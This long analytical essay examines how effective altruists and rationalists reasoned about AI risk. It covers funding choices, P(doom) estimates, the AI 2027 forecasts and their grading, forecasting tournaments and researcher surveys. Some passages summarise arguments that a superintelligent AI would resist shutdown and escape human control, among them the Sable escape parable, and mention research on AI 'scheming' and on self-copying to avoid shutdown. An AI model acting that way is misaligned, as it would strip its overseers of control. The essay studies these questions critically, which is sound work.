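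With tropical diseases, effective altruists mostly paid for more of what already worked. One interviewee called it "more like a supply line thing". The parasitologist Alan Fenwick had founded the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, which treats people for parasitic worms. After GiveWell and Giving What We Can recommended it in 2011, it received donations he had not expected. He went to effective altruist events, but effective altruists rarely worked with him or other scientists on anything new.

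Several interviewees had lost some confidence in their figures. One said that people now give their estimates wider margins of error. Another described paying for an expensive trial that found hardly any effect, and suspected that people in the movement had "gotten tired of that level of rigour". That remark supports critics who saw the shift to more speculative causes as a move away from evidence, though it is one person's impression. GiveWell removed Fenwick's charity from its list of top charities in 2022.

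Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells, posed a different problem because almost no data existed. Animal Charity Evaluators gave the non-profit New Harvest "Standout Charity" status in 2015. The evaluator later described its own cost-effectiveness estimate for the group as "too speculative". The Good Food Institute, another non-profit, had projected that cultured meat could become competitive in about a decade, but Animal Charity Evaluators thought 10 to 70 years was more realistic.

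Some people in the industry resented the attention. One scientist complained of effective altruists' dogmatism and "lack of humility", but welcomed the money they had brought in. Another interviewee objected that outsiders used a tiny equation to justify their spending. These critics had expertise that the donors lacked, but people who work on a technology also have reasons to prefer donors who ask fewer questions.

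Open Philanthropy had trouble finding anyone it could treat as an established authority on AI safety. Before making the subject a priority in 2015, it did what it called a "shallow investigation". According to Taillandier and colleagues, this consisted of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already raised the alarm about global catastrophes. Such people can explain an argument well, but talking to them is a poor way to find out how many experts reject it.

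Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser warned that neither expert surveys nor extrapolation from current progress could reliably predict breakthroughs. Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists justified funding AI safety mainly by how much good it might do, much less by evidence that the work would succeed.

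One computer science student told them that he had at first rejected the arguments about AI safety because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which concerns how many people should exist and how well off they should be. Expected value partly explains the change, since someone who starts to count future people has more reason to work on a danger they still think unlikely. But population ethics has no bearing on how machine learning works, so it gave him no reason to think the danger more likely.

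Critics often point out that the network rewards people who believe in AI risk. For much of this period academia also rewarded people who stayed away from the subject, so scepticism among professors was not a neutral standard either. One computer science professor said that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that if he did, he would lose funding and could not support as many students.

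Interviewees disagreed about whether the movement should prioritise AI at all. A researcher at Open Philanthropy saw "a little bit of a disconnect" between leaders who had moved towards existential risk and other members. A fellow at Bostrom's institute hoped that longtermism was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Taillandier and colleagues see two conflicting ideals of philanthropy behind this dispute, one in which many independent donors bet on radical breakthroughs and another in which experts guide steady progress.

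Divisions like these are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single ideology running from Huxley to OpenAI. But doubts expressed in an interview have little effect if the money goes to the same place anyway. Effective altruists often admitted that they knew very little, then argued that this made an early, risky investment worthwhile. If donors can treat both good evidence and missing evidence as reasons to give, they need some other rule for when to stop.

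### One message for the public and another for members

In *Effective Altruism and the Strategic Ambiguity of 'Doing Good'* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues that from the beginning the movement told the public and new recruits about global poverty, while its core members were mainly interested in AI and the rest of a transhumanist agenda that was "hidden in plain sight". She therefore thinks that the movement's apparent turn towards AI was not a real change.

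Several facts support her, as does Cremer's account of the scoring system. Many of the movement's early members came from LessWrong, so some interest in AI was present early. Some members also recommended caution about what to tell outsiders. In 2014 Peter Wildeford, then named Peter Hurford, told LessWrong readers that they had a limited supply of "weirdness points" and should spend them wisely.

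Other facts fit less well with the idea of a hidden agenda. Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute in public and later published his reasons for changing his mind, which is not how someone with a settled private agenda would behave. Members also discussed AI on open websites, where any recruit could read about it. And GiveWell said it directed more than $140 million to its recommended charities in 2018 alone, which is a large sum if the charity work was only a cover.

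Gleiberman argues persuasively that introductory material and discussion among committed members differ in emphasis. Many movements begin with their least controversial ideas, however, and this is deceptive only if recruits are misled about what they are supporting. People who gave money for mosquito nets were not misled, because their donations bought nets. A student who joined to fight poverty and then found that friends and advisers wanted more people to work on AI had better grounds for complaint. Proving a deliberate strategy would require evidence that leaders agreed to avoid discussing AI with newcomers until they were ready, and public writings are unlikely to contain it.

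### Distance from academia and peer review

The professor who feared for his funding was describing a gap between academics and researchers worried about AI, which later widened. According to Transformer, most academics until recently dismissed people who worked on existential risk from AI as "very fringe", in the words of David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. Researchers worried about AI therefore set up their own training programmes, funders and places to publish.

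Coefficient Giving, the main funder of this system, has given more than $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is also its main funder, so the article criticises arrangements that help fund the publication.

Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write such papers, and were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI.

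Peer review also has serious faults in computer science, where overworked reviewers sometimes use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Researchers throughout machine learning now post papers online before review, so AI safety researchers are not unusual in avoiding journals. But posting in public is still different from seeking comments mainly from colleagues who share one's assumptions.

Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside an AI model, keep rediscovering methods that others have already published. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues warned that a small, close-knit group had written most of the papers on "scheming" by AI systems, and that people who fear such behaviour may be too quick to see it. Summerfield's team took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

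Secrecy inside companies can have the opposite effect and lead to too few warnings. A former OpenAI employee recalled an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers before publication, mostly for how they would come across. Another former researcher said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. If so, outsiders may see exaggerated warnings from the independent groups and too few from the companies, and independent review would help with both.

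AI safety research is no longer completely isolated. Saphra calls it a "super, super hot topic" among students, and applications to the MATS fellowship have risen roughly twentyfold in three years. Safety papers now appear regularly at the main machine learning conferences, but their authors still collaborate mostly with one another. Researchers who analyzed more than 6,000 papers on AI safety and AI ethics found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other, and that a small number of papers provided most of the links between them.

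The meaning of that percentage depends on the relative size of the two fields. If they were equally large and people chose partners at random, half of all collaborations would stay within one field. If one field had 90% of the researchers, random choice would produce a figure of 82%. The study's other measures do point to a real separation, and suggest that few connections between the fields would survive the loss of some key people. But the study covers conference papers, so it leaves out work that appears only on LessWrong or a company's website, where outside reviewers have the least influence.

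## The claim that style does the work of evidence, 2024 to 2026

Much of the public case for AI risk comes from blog posts, online scenarios and popular books, which don't have to pass outside review. Several critics say this writing persuades through its form. A percentage can look like a measurement, and a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one. One way to test this criticism is to remove the percentage or the story and see how much of the argument remains.

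### Probabilities of extinction

People who work on AI risk often state a "P(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on these figures because nobody can justify them.

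Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the past accidents of similar drivers, but no past event closely resembles extinction by AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. The forum writer titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low estimate, but one that applies only to today's technology.

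A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate how often such impacts happen from thousands of smaller ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large the asteroid would have to be. There is no comparable theory for AI. Estimates based on the human brain's computation, like Cotra's, at best suggest when powerful AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

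That leaves each forecaster's own judgement. In a tournament held in late 2022, high estimates from AI experts were at least 100 times as large as low estimates from people with strong forecasting records. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't reveal a habit of overestimating rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows an event's true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two disagree about only one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that the first is better.

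That result depends on the even spread. An examiner who suspected the habit could instead use only events that are close to impossible. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, the chance that none of them happened would be only about 5%, so a few hundred forecasts could be enough to expose the habit. The harder problem is that those events would be unlike human extinction, and skill at forecasting them may not carry over to it.

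The usual reply is that people have to act whether or not they write down a number. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. Suppose the degree costs $200,000 and adds $800,000 to career earnings, but adds nothing if AI takes over the work first. Going is worthwhile on average if the chance of that is below 75%. A student who enrols without thinking about AI is in effect betting that the chance is below 75%. To decide, the student needs only a reason to think it is well below or well above 75%, not a precise estimate.

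The same holds for many policies. A cheap safety test may be worth requiring whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that suit a range of estimates. Their objection matters most for a costly measure such as halting AI development, which might be justified at 10% but not at 0.1%. Yet they also say that restricting development is likely to increase the risk. One reader commented on the essay that this claim is uncertain too.

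Giving a number can also reveal a disagreement that would otherwise stay hidden. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described her P(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that such figures are a poor way to communicate risk. But if she had said only that the risk was small, nobody would have known how large a chance she meant. Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, argues in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that probabilities for such risks are useful to policymakers and let people see later who predicted AI progress accurately. Lohn, in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but wants policymakers to use other ways of describing uncertainty as well.

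Müller and Spielkamp make a weaker version of the objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They complain that expected value calculations ideally need objective probabilities, such as the frequency of heads in many coin tosses, while surveys of AI scientists collect personal judgements. But decision theorists have worked with personal probabilities since Leonard Savage gave them a formal basis in 1954. Savage's theory requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, though they can be consistent without being based on good evidence.

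### How AI 2027 reached its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. In one ending the AI kills everyone, and in the other people slow AI development and survive. The website drew almost a million visitors within weeks. The scenario's stated goal was accuracy, and it came with charts, research supplements and code. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were later.

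Detail makes a story more persuasive and less likely to be true. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations. Forecasters who were asked about a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland gave a higher probability than those asked about a break alone. Yudkowsky warned readers of Overcoming Bias about this mistake in 2007. If a scenario contains 20 independent details and each is 95% likely, the chance that all of them are right is 36%. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, compares its story to a war game about Taiwan, which can prepare an army even if the real war unfolds differently.

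The date relied partly on a measure from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. An AI's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given success rate. The simpler of the project's two models started with a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate and assumed that it would double in 4.5 months. The model was used to estimate when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do a leading company's programming much faster and more cheaply than people. Eli Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 10 years, while his co-author Nikola Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough.

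The two forecasters gave about a 40% chance to steady doubling, and about the same to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. On that curve, an endless series of doublings fits inside 45 months:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.65 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The table shows how much this choice matters, leaving out the further speed-up that the forecasters expected from AI doing research.

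| Start | Target | Doublings | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 10 years | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the curve used in AI 2027's timeline forecast, an AI that could handle only 15 nanoseconds of human work would still reach the 10-year target in under four years. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal objected that the forecasters had given little reason to choose such a curve. METR's trend had only 11 data points, and titotal drew six curves that arguably fitted them. One predicted superhuman coders in 2026, another predicted them in the 2030s, and a third predicted that they would never arrive.

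The write-up of the project's preferred model showed a curve fitted to AI scores on RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, but the code never used the curve. It relied instead on Lifland and Jurkovic's own estimates of when AI would match the best humans on the test. titotal first called the write-up false on this point, then withdrew the word because a table did list those estimates. Even so, this is the clearest case in AI 2027 of a chart that makes a judgement look like a calculation.

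The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 and accepted several corrections. Those corrections, along with fixes from another critic and some of the project's own, moved the simpler model's median date for superhuman coders, using Lifland's inputs, from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project stood by the accelerating curve. It argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a reason to expect acceleration at some point, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has begun or that 10% is the right figure.

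The project also argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a sympathetic response to titotal, accepted much of the critique but defended models of this kind. A rough model can help its makers notice when their beliefs conflict. But readers who saw the charts could easily have thought that the date came from the data, when it depended heavily on the forecasters' judgement.

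### How the predictions fared

The story contained many predictions that people could later check. The table draws on AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) and its August update, and takes revenue figures from Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
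| The leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI's valuation was $500 billion in October 2025 |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | Anthropic was earning around $65 billion |
| China combines its AI projects by mid-2026 | No sign of this by August 2026 |

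In February 2026 the project estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the story's pace. Averaging the predictions differently would have given 75% or 84%, so the project did not choose the most flattering method. By August its estimate was 70–90% (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put AI's effect on the speed of AI research five months ahead of the story. They relied on METR's rough estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. They now expect AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down.

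Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period. FutureSearch's assessment is more useful, because its forecasters had studied the models beforehand and predicted later dates. A year later, they found many of AI 2027's specific predictions "scarily close" to reality.

This record supports the forecasters' judgement but can't yet support the disputed curve. Todd reports that AI reached a three-hour time horizon at 80% success in April 2026. Going from 15 minutes to three hours takes about 16 months with steady doubling and 14 months on the accelerating curve, and noise in the data could easily hide such a small difference. Accurate revenue forecasts are also weak evidence of whether an AI would turn against people, the story's most important claim.

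### Doubt about the model itself

In *EA Safety* (2026), Venkatesh Rao, a blogger with many friends among rationalists, writes that he thinks they are good at expressing uncertainty "within a model" but much less comfortable with uncertainty "about the model". A forecaster may lower an estimate from 80% to 60% without asking whether people in another discipline or moral tradition see something that the calculation can't represent.

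Some published work fits this description. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, Bates argued that an average can mislead when estimates differ by orders of magnitude. If the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1%, 1% or 40%, the average is about 14%, although the risk is probably 1% or less. Bates's own best estimate was 1.6%. Bates questioned how people combine probabilities but still treated the problem as one of multiplying them.

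The AI Futures Project has gone further, adjusting its forecasts to allow for mistakes it hasn't found. Lifland had set his own median for superhuman coders at 2030, later than the original model's December 2028, because he expected the model to contain such mistakes. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead lowered the new model's estimate of the chance that coding would be automated by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, partly for the same reason. Lifland and colleagues also stopped relying mainly on time horizons after listing "huge weaknesses" in the method, and gave more weight to how much AI speeds up programming.

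Kokotajlo became slightly more confident that month because three methods gave similar dates. He had chosen the inputs for all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be. The team admits in a footnote that it may have been "subconsciously biased" towards its existing views.

Effective altruists have also questioned their moral premises. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose weighing moral theories by how likely each is to be right. This takes other traditions seriously, but mostly by making them inputs to another calculation, which is the habit Rao describes. Open Philanthropy's policy of "worldview diversification" is a better counterexample. Under it, Open Philanthropy divided money among different views of what matters, partly because the organization did not trust one scale to rank them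 all.

Rao is therefore right that the community often expresses doubt as a number, but he is wrong if he means that its members never question their framework. His claim also needs a limit, because if every allowance for a model's mistakes counts as uncertainty inside a larger model, no forecast could count as evidence against it.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's parables

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Many of its chapters open with parables, and its middle part tells the story of an AI called Sable that escapes its makers and destroys humanity. Without the stories and analogies, the core argument is roughly this:

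1. Companies do not write an AI's goals. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training.
2. Many different goals could produce that behaviour, so a superintelligent AI would probably want something its makers did not intend.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the AI off.
4. A superintelligence that wanted to escape human control would succeed.
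5. Its makers could not correct their mistake afterwards, and tests on weaker AIs could not guarantee that they had avoided one.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should agree to stop anyone from building such an AI.

The argument is coherent without the parables, so they don't hide a gap in its structure. The dispute is about how likely each step is. Someone who treats the five steps as independent and gives each a 90% chance should give the conclusion a 59% chance. To reach 95%, they would need to be about 99% sure of every step. Yudkowsky calls this kind of calculation the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thinks people who split an argument into stages give each stage too low a probability and overlook other routes to the same outcome.

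The best-known analogy supports the second step. Evolution favoured people who left more descendants, yet humans invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. This is evidence as well as illustration, because a selection process really did produce goals that differ from what it selected for. But it is only one case, and MacAskill argued in a short review that AI training differs in important ways, since developers can watch an AI in many situations, change what they reward and train it again.

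Clara Collier, reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Asterisk*, thought it needed an argument that AI would become superintelligent in a sudden leap, because if progress were gradual, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Adam Becker complained in *The Atlantic* that Yudkowsky and Soares had not made a scientific case based on evidence.

Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't require a leap. However gradual progress is, some AI will be the first that could defeat humanity, and nobody will have tested their methods on one that powerful. This is true, but gradual progress still matters, because engineers learn more from a system slightly weaker than the dangerous one than from a much weaker one. Yudkowsky and Soares say they use parables to make some points easier to grasp. The book also discusses real AI behaviour, and its website answers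 objections at length.

The Sable story is harder to defend as evidence. In 2007 Yudkowsky himself warned against generalising from fiction, because a storyteller decides what happens. By that standard, the story describes one imaginable route to extinction without giving any information about how likely it is.

### Length, vocabulary and the critics' own devices

Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, had already made a broader case in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that hopes for superintelligence, space colonies and digital immortality rest on speculation that appeals to technology billionaires. He is most convincing on physics. Mars has dangerous radiation and toxic soil, and he argues that Earth would be easier to live on than Mars even after an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs.

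His arguments about AI are less conclusive. He doubts that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep growing, and points out that exponential trends end. Both points may be right, but an AI could be dangerous without unlimited intelligence, and a trend can last for decades before it stops. Discussing AI alongside Mars can make the two seem equally far-fetched, although the obstacles to living on Mars have no bearing on what software can do.

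Length can hide the weaknesses in an argument, because few readers check all of it. titotal had to read the code to discover that the RE-Bench curve had no effect on the forecast, and needed almost as many words as the original write-up to explain this and the other problems. But titotal could check the forecast only because the forecasters had published so much. A short opinion piece predicting superhuman coders in 2027 would have contained far less to examine.

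Private vocabulary causes a different problem when people use the same term to mean different things, as they did in the argument over infinite time horizons. titotal took the phrase to mean that an AI could do tasks that would take a person forever, and found the idea unreasonable. The AI Futures Project meant that an AI could do every task humans can do, however long it takes them. Both sides used METR's term, and the project later said such differences had led people to talk past one another.

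Critics use many of the same devices. Narayanan and Kapoor begin by imagining that they had predicted an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. The example fairly illustrates that a forecast needs reasons behind it, but it also makes AI forecasts look sillier than they are, because researchers can study existing AI systems but not aliens. Rao coins the term "EA formation" for a network that runs from philanthropy to parts of the AI industry. Like "TESCREAL", the label makes it easy to attribute one person's habits to everyone it covers. Müller and Spielkamp object to speculative catastrophes, then propose that human rights violations could erode democracy and eventually lead civilisation to collapse. They call this about as plausible as collapse caused by misaligned AI, without estimating how likely either is.

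The rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thanked titotal for the substance of the critique but objected to the word "bad" in its title, which gives readers the verdict before the evidence. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast, saying it would be just as shaky. This is reasonable, but it makes critics hard to compare with forecasters. For instance, titotal was confident that AI could not set off an intelligence explosion through software alone, but gave no probability or date that anyone could grade as Kokotajlo and his colleagues graded theirs.

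## Testing that claim against forecasts, surveys and AI behaviour

If style and membership produced the belief that AI is dangerous, that belief should be rare among people with no ties to the communities. Believers should also have a poor record on forecasts that can now be checked, because agreement would have earned them more friends and jobs than accuracy. The misbehaviour they predicted should mostly be absent from real AI systems. Evidence on all three points has built up since 2022, but much of it concerns how capable AI would become, and a group can be right about that and still be wrong about whether AI will kill everyone.

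### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity from June to October 2022. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the tournament had 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts for a second discussion, and everyone forecast again. The institute offered bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

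According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

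If evidence were all that divided the two groups, sharing it for four months should have brought them closer. It did not, which supports the suspicion that something else also divided them, but that suspicion applies to the superforecasters as much as to the experts. The format may also have been poor for changing minds. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Most of the debate took place in written comments, and one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the subject by then.

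About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' forecasts is therefore partly a gap between people inside and outside the movement, and the medians alone can't separate the effects of membership and expertise. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore come from people's general views about danger, which they could have held before joining the movement.

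### Eleven worried experts and eleven sceptics

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, on AI risk alone. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were worried about AI. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff and other effective altruists had referred the worried experts. This group is therefore useful for studying what the movement believes, but it poorly represents experts in general.

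The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant spent 31, and each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because politicians and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

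By Bayes' rule, a sceptic who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% should raise it to 20% only after seeing evidence about 200 times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The sceptics found no evidence nearly that strong in the project.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", events that would change their minds most if they happened by 2030. In the institute's illustration, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and considers an event with a 20% chance of happening. The sceptic would raise the estimate to 3.37% if the event happened and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't. The average of these estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, must be 1%, because someone who expects to be more worried later already has a reason to be more worried now.

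One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the median pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. So most of the disagreement was not about anything the participants expected to observe by 2030.

Both groups expected powerful AI by 2100. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would by then outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put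 the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

These differences came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones on arrival, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. It also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted were much use for prediction.

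This last difference is some of the best evidence that a style of argument matters. It shows that the two sides disagree about what counts as a good reason, but not who is right. "The world usually changes slowly" is also an assumption that people bring to the evidence on AI. Both groups said they would learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. The institute thought this more likely reflected trust in their peers' reasoning than a wish to fit in, but it had not tested this.

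Open Philanthropy funded the study and had already spent heavily on AI risk, which is a reason to check the study's design. But the result was awkward for the funder, since the sceptics spent more than twice as long on the project and remained almost entirely unpersuaded.

### How the short-term forecasts scored

The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts, including those for four questions about AI.

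| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
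| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters gave it. If the results were independent, the experts' forecasts made the whole set about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But all four probably have the same cause, faster AI progress than either group expected, and if so they count for little more than one result.

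The experts also expected more from green technology than the superforecasters did, but there their forecast was less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, compared with the superforecasters' $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. So the AI experts may have been closer partly because specialists expect a lot from the technology they study, which happened to be right for AI.

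Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how much long-term risk they saw. This counts against the idea that people who fear AI are generally poor forecasters, but it also means they can't use their short-term record as proof that they are right about extinction.

Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended existing trends. Extending trends worked well in this tournament partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly. One of the researchers Severin Field surveyed dismissed this method, complaining that people with a "scientific brain" know you can't predict the future by extending a graph.

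Another set of forecasts came from people closer to the communities' views. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, their combined forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores and too low on revenue. It was too high on public attention to AI, which people who follow the subject closely can easily overestimate.

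Experts as a whole were divided even about capabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey from the Forecasting Research Institute's later panel, in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems, by 2040. A quarter put it at around 81% or higher, and another quarter at around 30% or lower.

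### What AI researchers think

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals four times since 2016. It has ties to the AI safety community, but most of the researchers it contacts do not. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the 2023 survey went to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. Respondents estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5% in most versions of the survey and 10% in one.

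When Grace (2024) presented these results in *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a reader objected that researchers who weren't worried might not have opened the survey. The response rate alone can't rule this out. If half of the 15% who replied put the risk at 5% or more, the share of everyone contacted who would say the same could be anything from 7.5% to 92.5%, depending on the views of those who didn't reply.

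Grace's other checks are more informative. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Only about one in ten said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median answer among those who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" was 5%, the same as for everyone else.

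This is the best evidence against the claim that membership alone produces concern about AI, because people who have barely thought about the subject are unlikely to have spent years on LessWrong. But it is weak evidence that AI is dangerous, because such people's answers show little more than that the idea seems possible to them.

The wording of a question also affects the answers. Researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but the date was 2116 when the question was about occupations instead of tasks. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions instead of reporting only the one about tasks, which gives the earlier date.

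Estimates of small probabilities may be even more sensitive to how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds of 1 in some number, the median was about 750,000 times smaller, or roughly 1 in 15 million. An employee of the institute expected the effect to be weaker among experts, who mostly had views already, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. Even a much weaker effect could turn 5% into a fraction of 1%. The figure from AI researchers is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the risk, though it is evidence that many of them take the risk seriously.

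The newest wave dates from 2024, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* summarises the respondents' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. People can want that for reasons other than fear of extinction, such as job losses.

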